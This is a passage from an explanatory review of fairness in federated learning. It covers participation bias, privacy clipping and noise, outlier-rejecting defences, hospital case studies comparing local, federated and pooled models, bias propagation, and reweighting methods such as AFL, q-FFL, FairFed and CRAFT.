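FedAvg was supposed to weight the clients equally, but the result is almost ideal for the first client and very poor for the second. If the same value were best for both clients, their availability wouldn't matter. *FedeRage* (2026) describes more generally how differences between clients' data amplify the effect of unequal participation. In its example, three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. Those two make up 40 per cent of the clients but supply only 10 per cent of the updates.

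Slow devices are a common reason for unequal participation. A server that waits for every device can go only as fast as the slowest, so designers often set a deadline or leave slow devices out. *Fairness in Federated Learning* calls the result "participation bias". In asynchronous training, the server instead updates the global model as soon as any device responds. This excludes no one, but fast devices respond more often and so update the model more often.

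*Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025) measured the share of updates supplied by each of five classes of hardware. The two fastest classes supplied 62.1 per cent of the updates and the two slowest 21.9 per cent. When the server gave each new update more weight, training went faster, but the share from the two fastest classes rose to 80.2 per cent and the share from the two slowest fell to 10.8 per cent. The slowest devices also had markedly lower accuracy.

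*Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) tested what happens when the server excludes slow devices from training a model that predicts where a phone's owner will go next. Leaving out the cheapest class of phone hardly changed overall accuracy, but the study's fairness score fell by 16.23 per cent and the gaps between all classes of device widened. Excluding slow devices makes the system faster, and an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the loss of fairness.

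These differences between devices can affect communities unequally. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that a device's hardware often correlates strongly with its owner's demographic and socioeconomic status. People with old phones and slow connections may therefore have less influence on a model they use as much as anyone else. This is much less of a problem for hospitals and banks, because they can usually take part in every round.

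### Privacy noise and defences against attack

Clients in federated learning keep their records, but their updates can still reveal something about those records. Differential privacy can limit this during training. In each round, the system shrinks any update that exceeds a maximum length, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total of the updates. Both steps can affect some communities more than others.

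Clipping shortens long updates the most, and these often come from clients whose data the model fits poorly. If the maximum length is 1, an update of length 0.8 is unaffected, but an update of length 4 loses three quarters of its length. Clipping can therefore reduce how much a community's updates correct the model when the model is inaccurate for that community.

Noise is a problem mainly for small communities. Suppose one community has 1,000 clients and another has 10, and each client's update includes a change of 0.1 that helps only its own community. These changes add up to 100 for the large community and 1 for the small one. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would hide the small community's change but not the large community's.

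*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives these effects mathematically for a simple type of neural network. It identifies three sources of unequal harm: features that are weak relative to the noise, gradients (the direction and size of a training step) that need more clipping, and unequal amounts of data. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adds that groups the model easily confuses with each other can also lose more accuracy, and treats the choice of clipping limit as one way to reduce the harm.

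Defences against malicious clients can have a similar effect. An attacker can join training and submit a model designed to damage the global one. Since the server can't inspect anyone's data, many defences look for models that differ from the rest. Krum discards models that are far from their nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. But an honest client with unusual data may also submit an unusual model, so these defences may exclude its contribution too.

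Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, built a small example with six honest clients. The model had to learn the logical function OR, which is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. One combination of inputs occurred only at the sixth client, where it made up half the data. Without a defence against attackers, the model was always right for every client. With either Krum or the trimmed mean as a defence, it was still always right for the first five clients but was right only half the time for the sixth, because the defence removed that client's contribution. Overall accuracy was still 92 per cent.

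Rance and Svoboda designed this example to produce an extreme result, so it shows that such harm is possible, not how large it usually is. In their tests on census data, the trimmed mean increased the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data by a median of 1.95 percentage points over three trials, and Krum increased it by 0.53. Both increases are small and could be due to chance.

A third defence, which clips updates and adds a small amount of noise, increased the gap by 51.72 points. It also reduced overall accuracy from about 85 to 76 per cent, roughly what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. The noise may have left the model with little ability to identify high earners. If so, the large gap reflects a badly damaged model more than a subtle bias against one group.

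The problem with discarding unusual models is hard to avoid because the same model can come from an honest client or a malicious one, depending on the task. In the OR example, the sixth client's model is correct. If the task were to copy one of the two inputs, an identical model could be sabotage. A server that receives only the model can't distinguish these cases.

Rance and Svoboda also tried rejecting updates that made the model less fair, a check the server can run if it has suitable test data. In another small example, this defence reduced accuracy for the client with rare data from 100 to 75 per cent. Learning from that client would eventually have made the model fairer, but its updates widened the gap at first, so the server rejected them.

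## Is the gap larger or smaller than it would be without federation?

A federated model may serve one hospital badly, but that doesn't mean federation is to blame. The gap might have been just as large if the hospitals had trained their models another way. They have two main alternatives: they could pool their records and train one model on all of them, or each could train a local model on its own data. Federation can widen the gap compared with pooled training and still narrow it compared with local models, as in this invented example:

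| Training | Large hospital's accuracy | Small hospital's accuracy | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local models | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Federated model | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Pooled model | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

Federation doubles AD compared with pooling but halves it compared with local models. Hospitals deciding whether to join a network should usually compare the shared model with their own, because privacy rules often prevent them from pooling records. (A later section discusses whether local models are also the right standard of fairness.) An engineer trying to improve the federated training method should compare it with pooled training, which uses the same data, so any real difference comes from how the clients train and how the server combines their models.

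If the same hospitals are best and worst served under the local and federated models, the change in AD is the best-served hospital's accuracy gain minus the worst-served hospital's. Moving from local models to the federated one changes AD by 0.01 − 0.11 = −0.10. AD can therefore rise even when every hospital gains, if the best-served hospital gains more than the worst-served one. A large gain at a small hospital narrows the gap only if that hospital was already badly served.

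### Brain scans with pooled and federated training

In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) compared federated and pooled training on BraTS 2020, a set of MRI scans from 369 patients with brain tumours. They kept 55 patients for testing and divided the other 314 almost equally among four simulated hospitals. To imitate different scanners, they left the first hospital's images unchanged, altered the contrast at the second, shifted and rescaled the brightness at the third, and added noise and blur at the fourth.

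The model has to mark the tumour in each image. Naseer and colleagues scored it with the Dice score, which measures how far the model's marking overlaps with the expert's:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap E|}{|M| + |E|}.$$

Here $M$ is the set of pixels the model marks and $E$ is the set the expert marked. If the expert marked 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 72 are in both sets, the Dice score is 144/180 = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The gap is the best hospital's average score minus the worst hospital's, which is AD with Dice in place of accuracy.

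The first of two tests used all the training images but only one run of each method. The second used five runs, with 200 randomly chosen images per hospital in each round, and left out pooled training.

| Method | All images: worst hospital | Gap | Five runs: worst hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.622 | 0.055 | – | – |
| FedAvg | 0.592 | 0.085 | 0.502 | 0.087 |
| FedProx | 0.560 | 0.094 | 0.487 | 0.103 |
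| FedBN | 0.584 | 0.081 | 0.497 | 0.086 |
| q-FedAvg | 0.596 | 0.081 | 0.508 | 0.094 |

The gap was 0.055 even with pooled data. FedAvg widened it by 0.030, and almost all of that came from the worst-served hospital, whose score fell by 0.030 while the best-served hospital's fell by only 0.002. The average over all four hospitals fell by 0.019, from 0.659 to 0.640.

Naseer and colleagues conclude that image appearance accounts for most of the gap and that federation widens it. They estimated how much each contributes from a single run of each method. In the five-run test, FedAvg's gap had a standard deviation of roughly 0.01 between runs. If the runs on all the images vary about as much, the extra 0.030 from federation is probably real, but its size is uncertain. They report results only for the strongest image changes, so we can't tell how the gap grows as scanners become less alike.

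The other three methods are designed to handle differences between clients. FedProx adds a penalty that keeps each client's model close to the global one during local training. FedBN lets each hospital keep its own statistics for standardising signals inside the network. q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients with high losses.

FedProx scored 0.015 lower than FedAvg for the worst-served hospital. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.019). The result is borderline, because Naseer and colleagues compared three methods with FedAvg, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017. They suggest that FedProx kept the hospitals' models too close to a global model that already favoured the clean images. q-FedAvg had the best score for the worst-served hospital in both tests, but its lead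 over FedAvg could easily be chance (p = 0.436).

The four federated methods ranked in the same order in both tests by the worst-served hospital's score, but not by the size of the gap. q-FedAvg tied for the smallest gap in the first test and had the second-largest in the second, even though it still had the highest score of the four for the worst-served hospital. In that second test, q-FedAvg scored 0.006 higher than FedAvg at the worst-served hospital and 0.013 higher at the best-served one, so its gap was larger. Naseer and colleagues therefore treat the worst-served hospital's score as their main measure. The matching order is only modest support for this choice, because FedAvg, FedBN and q-FedAvg differed by less than the margins of error.

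They trained no local models, so their experiment can't show whether the worst-served hospital would have done better on its own.

### Do hospitals do better than they would alone?

Studies of real hospital networks are fairly rare. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 612 studies of federated learning, of which only 5.2 per cent concerned clinical applications in practice. Most of the real-network studies that compare hospitals report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A difference in AUC between hospitals isn't the same as AD, since a model can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still be less accurate at one of them.

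An early large example is EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient will need. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained it on 16,148 cases from 20 institutions. On each institution's own patients, the average AUC was 0.795 for the local models and 0.920 for the federated model. Institutions with few cases, or very few severe ones, benefited markedly.

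The institutions had between 24 and 2,994 cases, and the supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* gives the improvement at six of them. At the lowest of three cut-offs for severity, AUC rose by 0.010 to 0.013 at the largest institution, 0.078 to 0.094 at one with 853 cases, and 0.040 to 0.057 at one with 346. The largest institution gained least, but the smallest of the six didn't gain most. These ranges are given as 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they look too narrow, because the one for the institution with 346 cases excludes zero even though its p-value is 0.083.

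More recent studies found a similar pattern. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared local and federated models using data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. The clearest gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the smallest, which had 86, federation raised AUC by 0.351 with a neural network and by 0.368 with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. At the two largest hospitals, the local neural network was slightly better than the federated one. At a hospital in Luziânia, federation lowered the neural network's AUC by 0.088 (95 per cent interval 0.027 to 0.153).

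For most of the 21 hospitals, the interval for the change in AUC included zero. Even the smallest hospital's large gain is imprecise. That hospital kept about 17 people, a fifth of its patients, for testing, and the interval for its random forest ran from 0.09 to 0.63.

Wichmann and colleagues also checked whether hospitals in poorer regions gained more. The South and Southeast are Brazil's two richest regions, but with the random forest, hospitals in the South gained 0.095 on average and those in the Southeast only 0.025. Hospitals in the South had an average of 397 patients in the study, compared with 1,217 in the Southeast. This suggests that a shortage of data matters more than a shortage of money, but the evidence is weak because there are only five regions. Regional income is also a poor guide to whether a particular hospital has old scanners or too few staff.

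In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after heart surgery using 43,926 training cases from 23 US hospitals. They used a federated method with a single round of communication instead of FedAvg. Each hospital trains its own model, and another model learns how to combine the predictions. In later patients from the same network, AUC for any kidney injury was 0.770 with local models, 0.826 with the federated method and 0.856 with pooled data. The hospitals with the fewest cases gained most from federation. A local model beat the federated one at only one hospital for any kidney injury, but at four or five hospitals, generally the largest, for the more severe kinds.

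Five of the hospitals had too few cases to train a local model. Three of these reached an AUC above 0.80 with the federated method, and four did with pooled data. Such hospitals have no local accuracy to compare with, so a study that calculates the gap between local models has to leave them out and will understate how much federation helps.

These studies report who gained, but they don't give the spread between hospitals before and after. A few smaller ones make that comparison possible:

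| Task | Measure of the gap | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine angles, four hospitals | Largest minus smallest average error | 10.6° | 2.1° | 1.9° |
| Heart disease, four hospitals | Standard deviation of accuracy | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | – |
| Long intensive-care stays, two hospitals | Difference in AUC | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The spine figures come from *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, which used real hospitals' images in a simulated network. The model estimates angles from each image, including the sacral slope, the tilt of the bone at the base of the spine. With FedAvg, the average error for the sacral slope fell from 11.1 to 5.4 degrees at one hospital with few images and from 16.5 to 6.9 at another. It also fell at the two larger hospitals, from 5.9 to 5.1 and from 6.5 to 4.9. No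 hospital's error rose, and the gap between the highest and lowest errors shrank from 10.6 to 2.0 degrees, or by about 80 per cent.

The heart-disease study, *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), is the only one of the three to measure accuracy. FedProx raised accuracy over local models by 3.8 percentage points at the largest hospital (242 patients), 6.5 at the next (205), 9.5 at the third (160) and 8.4 at the smallest (98). FedProx's poor result on the brain scans came from a comparison with FedAvg, so the two findings are compatible. The heart-disease figures are rough. Even if the smallest hospital had tested the model on all 98 patients, an accuracy of 85 per cent would have a standard error of 3.6 points.

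*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* is the exception. At two University of Florida hospitals, in Gainesville and Jacksonville, the local models had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89 for predicting long stays in intensive care. A federated model trained with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for client drift, had an AUC of 0.90 at Gainesville but only 0.87 at Jacksonville. Pooled training gave 0.89 at both. Federation therefore widened the gap compared with both local and pooled training. Jacksonville's local model was already good, so the hospital had little to gain from federation. Its loss was small, but the confidence intervals for its local and federated models don't overlap.

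### How one client's bias can reach the others

Joining a network can also expose a client to problems in other clients' data. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) studied this with census data from 51 clients (the US states and Puerto Rico), each with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. It measured group fairness within each client rather than AD between clients. The main measure was the equalized odds gap, the largest difference between groups in either the true or the false positive rate. The table shows averages over the clients.

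| Prediction and groups compared | Local | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| High income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

Federation widened the gap between men and women in income predictions, but it narrowed the racial gaps for insurance and employment by a larger amount. Chang and Shokri say in their abstract that federated learning produces more bias than pooled training. That was true for income, but the two methods gave about the same results on the other two census tasks. Even for income, the difference between pooled training and FedAvg in the first row is smaller than the pooled model's standard deviation between runs (0.030). The evidence is clearer for demographic parity, where the gap between the sexes was 0.203 with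 pooled training and 0.217 with FedAvg, and the standard deviations were below 0.01.

Federation's effect on the fairness of income predictions differed greatly between states. States whose local models had the largest gaps between groups tended to get a fairer model from federation, and states with small gaps tended to get a less fair one. Some of this correlation is built into the calculation, because the benefit is the local gap minus the federated gap. A state whose local gap was large by chance would appear to benefit even if federation had no effect.

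Chang and Shokri have more direct evidence that bias spreads. In each round, they recalculated the average model without one client's contribution and measured how the gap changed at the other clients. Leaving out a client with a very biased local model made the average model fairer for the others, and leaving out one with a fairer local model made it less fair. The harm from the most biased clients built up throughout training.

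Chang and Shokri traced the effect to 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, about 6 per cent, which applied directly to the input for the person's sex. Biased clients made these parameters larger during local training, and averaging passed the increase on to all clients. When Chang and Shokri multiplied these parameters by 0.1 in the finished model, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and reduced accuracy to 0.67.

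Such a simple repair may not work elsewhere. If a model doesn't receive sex or race as an input, it can still use related information, such as a postcode, and the bias may then involve many more parameters.

In the income task, federation also raised average accuracy from 0.738 to 0.785. Nearly every state gained, and by similar amounts, so AD between the states probably changed little. However, most states' models became less fair between men and women.

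Later work supports the finding that clients benefit unequally. In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) removed sex, race and marital status from the inputs and altered the data of 20 states so that half had a bias related to sex and the other half had a bias related to marital status. They tested three federated methods designed to reduce bias. Only some states got a fairer model than they could have trained locally with a bias-reducing method, although more states gained accuracy than fairness. Grouping states with the same kind of bias and training a separate model for each group improved fairness but slightly reduced accuracy.

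The evidence for language models is harder to interpret. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues varied how many of three clients had training texts full of stereotypes. They measured how far the model's preference for stereotyped sentences departed from an even 50 per cent. For Llama 3, the departure was 19.7 points before this training. After training with FedAvg, it was 18.2 points when all three clients had clean data, 21.1 when one had biased data and 20.3 when all three did. Three biased clients thus produced a smaller departure than one, which is not what we would expect if bias simply spread from client to client. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mixture of biased and clean data gives the model conflicting signals, but they don't test this explanation.

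### When federation narrows or widens the gap

Federation narrows the gap relative to local models when the worst-served communities have too little data of their own and other clients' data are similar enough to help. How much data is enough depends on the task. In the Brazilian study, the clearest gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) trained larger models on records from three institutions and found that local models generally needed several thousand examples to match a model trained on the other two institutions' records.

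A small client also benefits if at least one partner is large. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) compared networks with the same total amount of data. One large site and several small ones produced a better model than sites of equal size, especially when the total was small. The suggested reason is that the large site learns a good model early, which the small sites can then build on. So a large client's extra weight in the average doesn't necessarily harm the small ones.

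Federation can widen the gap compared with local models when a badly served community has unusual data or already has enough to train a good model. In the census data, for example, a model trained only on doctorate holders was more accurate for them than the shared model. The hospital in Luziânia also did better with a local model, which Wichmann and colleagues attribute to differences between its data and the other hospitals'.

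Federation gives a model no more data than pooled training does, so it has less scope to narrow the gap. Federation made almost no difference to the gap for the spine images but increased it by 0.030 for the brain scans. Client drift is a likely reason for such increases. Pooled training also left a large gap for the brain scans, and in such cases making federation work more like pooled training won't be enough to close the gap.

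A hospital can find out which case it is in by testing the shared model and its local model on the same held-out patients. But the hospitals with the most to gain have the fewest patients to test on. With about 17 test patients, the smallest Brazilian hospital could establish that the shared model was better, but not whether the improvement was slight or very large.

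## Can training be changed so that accuracies come out closer?

FedAvg gives small communities little influence, so the earliest methods for narrowing the accuracy gap give more weight to communities with high losses. More recent methods change how the server combines conflicting updates, and others train separate models for different communities.

### Minimax training as a game

Mohri and colleagues proposed agnostic federated learning (AFL), a form of minimax training, which minimises the loss of the worst-served community. It solves

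$$\min_w \max_\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w).$$

Here $F_k$ is the average loss on community $k$, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and add up to one. FedAvg sets each weight to the client's share of the data. AFL instead chooses the parameters $w$ to minimize the largest total that any choice of weights can produce. The total is largest when all the weight is on the community with the highest loss, so AFL trains the model to reduce that loss.

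Training takes many small steps for both sides:

1. Estimate each community's loss and gradient from a few of its examples.
2. Move the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the weighted loss.
3. Increase each community's weight in proportion to its loss, then find the nearest set of weights that adds up to one with none below zero.
4. Repeat, and use the average of the parameters over all the steps as the final model.

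Suppose two communities have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. The weights rise to 0.52 and 0.58. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.47 and 0.53. If the losses stayed the same, the second community would have all the weight after 17 steps. Usually the model improves for that community before then, and the weights stop moving when the losses are equal.

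If one client's labels are coin flips, as in the earlier example, all the weight ends up on that client, even though no model can predict its labels. A later section covers EAGLE, a method designed for hard-to-predict communities.

Giving a small community a large weight also makes the model depend on few examples. Mohri and colleagues prove a limit on how much higher the loss can be on new data than in training. Part of that limit shrinks with the square root of an effective number of examples,

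$$\frac{1}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2 / n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples from community $k$. With FedAvg's weights, this equals the full 32,561 examples in the Adult data. With equal weights for doctorate holders and everyone else, it is about 1,630, and with all the weight on doctorate holders it is 413. Mohri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for weights far from the communities' shares of the data. The same reasoning is behind their advice to group clients into larger communities.

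On the doctorate split, AFL raised accuracy for doctorate holders from 69.6 to 71.5 per cent and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2 to 80.2 per cent. The accuracy disparity (AD) fell from 12.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that reduction came from the lower accuracy for people without doctorates. In a population with the same make-up as the training data, the model would make correct predictions for 8 more doctorate holders and wrong predictions for 656 more of the others.

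The trade-off was better for the three types of clothing. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 74.5 per cent for shirts but fell by 1.3 points for T-shirts and 0.2 points for pullovers, so the average rose slightly. The trade-off was worse for the two kinds of text, where perplexity (lower is better) fell from 97.0 to 86.3 for written documents but rose from 62.5 to 78.5 for film dialogue.

### Raising losses to a power

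Li and colleagues wanted a method that could stop partway between FedAvg and minimax training. Their objective, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), raises each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's usual weight and $q$ is a number the designer chooses. The gradient of each term is $p_k F_k^q$ times the gradient of the client's ordinary loss. The factor $F_k^q$ acts as an extra weight that changes with the client's loss during training. If two clients have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, their extra weights are equal at $q = 0$, which is ordinary training. The weights are in the ratio 1:4 at $q = 1$, 1:16 at $q = 2$ and 1:1,024 at $q = 5$.

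As $q$ grows, the highest loss dominates the sum, and the objective approaches minimax training, which minimizes the highest loss. If one model gives two equally weighted clients losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and another gives both 0.6, minimax training would select the second, even though its average loss is higher (0.6 instead of 0.5).

| $q$ | Sum of powered losses, 0.2 and 0.8 | Sum of powered losses, 0.6 and 0.6 | Preferred model |
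|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | First |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | First |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | Second |

The usual weight $p_k$ is still in the formula, so a small community needs a larger $q$. Doctorate holders make up 1.27 per cent of the Adult data. If their loss were twice everyone else's, $q$ would have to be about 6.3 for their total weight to equal that of the rest. In AFL, a community's size doesn't limit its weight.

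Li and colleagues' training method for this objective, q-FedAvg, changes a FedAvg round as follows:

1. The server picks clients at random, with a higher chance for those with a higher $p_k$, and sends them the global model $w$.
2. Each client measures the model's loss $F_k$ on its own data and then trains as usual, which gives a local model $\bar{w}_k$.
3. The client calculates its update, $\Delta w_k = L(w - \bar{w}_k)$, where $L$ is one divided by the learning rate. It multiplies this update by $F_k^q$.
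4. It also calculates $h_k = qF_k^{q-1}\lVert \Delta w_k\rVert^2 + LF_k^q$, which estimates how sharply its powered loss curves.
5. The server adds up the weighted updates, divides by the sum of the $h_k$, and subtracts the result from $w$.

The division in the last step keeps the server from making too large an update when the loss raised to a power changes quickly. With it, designers also don't have to search for a new learning rate for every value of $q$.

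Suppose the update from the client with a loss of 0.2 would lower a parameter by 0.2, and the update from the client with a loss of 0.8 would raise it by 0.2, with $L = 1$. At $q = 0$ the updates cancel out and the parameter doesn't change. It rises by 0.11 at $q = 1$ and by 0.16 at $q = 2$. Increasing $q$ further barely changes the direction but eventually shortens the step. At $q = 20$ the parameter rises by only about 0.10, even though the client with the higher loss has practically all the weight.

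The table compares ordinary training with q-FFL on Li and colleagues' four main datasets. The worst and best tenths are tenths of the devices, ranked by accuracy. All figures except the variance are percentages.

| Data | $q$ | Average | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Artificial data | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
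| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

The improvement is most impressive on the vehicle data, where accuracy for the worst tenth rose by 27 points without lowering the average, and the standard deviation fell from about 17 to 7 points. The change on the Shakespeare data is within the variation between runs. The values of $q$ range from 0.001 to 5, and Li and colleagues give no rule for choosing one in advance. They suggest training several models with different values and using validation data to choose among them.

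"Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning" also tests a simpler method, giving every device the same weight. This usually made accuracy more uniform than q-FFL did on the training data, but less uniform on the test data. The paper's explanation is that fixed weights can make the model memorise the data from devices with very few examples. q-FFL gives a device less weight once its loss is small.

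On the doctorate split, they compared q-FFL with their own implementation of AFL.

| Training | Doctorate holders (%) | Everyone else (%) | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9 | 83.3 | 13.4 |
| AFL | 73.0 | 82.6 | 9.6 |
| q-FFL, smaller $q$ | 74.1 | 82.7 | 8.6 |
| q-FFL, larger $q$ | 74.4 | 82.4 | 8.0 |

q-FFL did slightly better than AFL for the worst-served community, which is the one AFL is supposed to protect. This is possible because AFL minimises the highest training loss, not the lowest test accuracy. But AFL's accuracy for doctorate holders varied by 2.2 points between runs, and with only five runs the difference could be chance. Compared with ordinary training, both methods clearly helped doctorate holders, and the cost to everyone else was smaller than in Mohri and colleagues' experiment.

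A high $q$ can make training slow. Li and colleagues saw no significant slowdown at the values they chose, but in Duan and colleagues' experiments q-FedAvg needed over 1,000 communication rounds, compared with about 5 for their own method, which trains with FedAvg and then adjusts the finished model. The shorter steps at high $q$ are one possible reason. Running 1,000 rounds may be only a nuisance for a dozen hospitals, but it is harder with phones because they are available much less often.

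AFL and q-FedAvg have also done less well in tests with more clients. In *CRAFT*, Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026) divided the handwriting dataset FEMNIST among 1,000 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Accuracy for the worst tenth of clients was 30.5 per cent with FedAvg, 30.1 per cent with AFL and 29.8 per cent with q-FedAvg. It reached 40.8 per cent with FedAvgM, which adds some of the previous rounds' movement to each update and is not designed for fairness. On the brain scans in the previous section, q-FedAvg's lead over FedAvg for the worst-served hospital could have been due to chance.

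Rare participation is a likely reason for AFL's poor results. If ten clients out of 1,000 take part in each round, each client takes part about once every 100 rounds, so the server's information about which clients have the highest loss is nearly always out of date. Reweighting also can't do much if the model is still poor for everyone. FedAvgM's result suggests that many of the badly served clients only needed more effective training.

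### Adding group fairness

q-FedAvg equalised accuracy across communities on the doctorate split but roughly tripled the equal opportunity difference (EOD) between men and women, and FairFed did the reverse. Their weighting rules help explain why.

Ezzeldin and colleagues designed FairFed to reduce the overall EOD. Each client first corrects for bias in its own training, for example by reweighting its records. The server begins with FedAvg's weights and changes them after every round. If $F$ is the overall EOD and $F_k$ is the EOD at client $k$, the client's mismatch is $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$, and its new weight is

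$$\omega_k^{\text{new}} = \omega_k^{\text{old}} - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average mismatch and $\beta$ controls the size of the change. The server then rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose three clients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overall EOD is 0.10, and the clients' own EODs are 0.12, 0 and 0.25. The mismatches are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.09. With $\beta = 1$, the new weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The client with the most unequal results loses weight, as intended. But the client where the model already treats both groups equally also loses some, because its EOD of 0 is further than average from the overall EOD.

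The weights are therefore not enough on their own. FairFed did better than local correction with ordinary averaging only when at least 40 per cent of clients corrected their own training for bias. With US states as clients, local correction alone had slightly widened the racial gap, and FairFed narrowed it from 0.062 to 0.050. In another test, the clients were three groups of hospital nurses and the model predicted their daily stress from wearable sensors. The EOD between men and women fell from 0.199 to 0.004, while accuracy, already not much better than guessing, fell from 56.7 to 55.6 per cent.

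Ezzeldin and colleagues also propose a version for uniform accuracy across clients. It replaces the mismatch with

$$\Delta_k = \eta\,|F - F_k| + (1-\eta)\,|a_k - \bar a|,$$

where $a_k$ is the client's accuracy, $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. This rule has a serious weakness. A client whose accuracy is far below the overall figure has a large mismatch, so it loses weight. q-FFL and AFL would give the same client more weight.

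This version still made accuracies more uniform in some tests. On one moderately uneven split of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the standard deviation of accuracy between clients was 0.046 with FedAvg and 0.031 with $\eta = 0.2$. However, the EOD between white and non-white defendants grew from 0.067 to 0.085. Ezzeldin and colleagues write that FairFed improves both measures on COMPAS, but with this setting the EOD was worse than FedAvg's at every level of heterogeneity they tested.

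Cui and colleagues turn group fairness into a limit that the model must meet at every client. Their method minimises the highest client loss, subject to

$$g_k(w) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every client } k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gap between groups at client $k$ and $\epsilon_k$ is the client's "fairness budget". A hospital with a budget of 0.05 tolerates a gap of five percentage points.

Reducing only the highest loss can push another client's loss above it, so Cui and colleagues use a smooth substitute for the maximum:

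$$\delta \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{F_k/\delta}.$$

If two clients have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the second gets 65 per cent of the weight at $\delta = 1$ and 99.8 per cent at $\delta = 0.1$. Training starts with a larger $\delta$ and reduces it whenever progress stalls. In each step, if the model is within all the budgets, the method reduces the smooth maximum. If the model exceeds a budget, the method reduces the excess gap without increasing the smooth maximum.

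Minimax training alone can leave some clients worse off than necessary. Suppose there are two clients and the highest loss can't go below 0.6. A model that gives the other client a loss of 0.5 then scores the same as one that gives it 0.3. Cui and colleagues therefore add a second stage that reduces the average loss without increasing any client's loss or breaking the fairness limits, though this may widen the gap between clients.

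On the doctorate split, Cui and colleagues' method met a budget of 0.01 for the racial gap in both communities, but not all of the methods they compared it with did. In the data from 11 hospitals, their method met a budget of 0.10. With a budget of 0.05, the other methods' gaps stayed at about 0.10. Cui and colleagues report their own largest gap as 0.68, probably a misprint for 0.068. If so, their method came closest but still exceeded the budget.

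### Correcting updates that conflict

The server can check whether its planned update would harm any client, instead of changing the clients' weights. It compares two clients' updates by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the products. If the sum is negative, the updates conflict, and a small step along one will tend to raise the other client's loss.

Wang and colleagues' method, also called CRAFT, requires the server's update to agree with the update from every client in the round. If $u_k$ is client $k$'s update rescaled to length 1, CRAFT finds the update $g$ that solves

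$$\min_g \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \hat g\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_k \cdot g = \rho_k \text{ for every client } k.$$

The target $\rho_k$ is the client's share of the data in that round, which is always positive. With millions of parameters and perhaps 100 clients, many updates meet these conditions. CRAFT chooses the one closest to $\hat g$, the direction of the previous round's update, so that the direction of training varies less as different clients take part. It solves the problem separately for each layer of the network.

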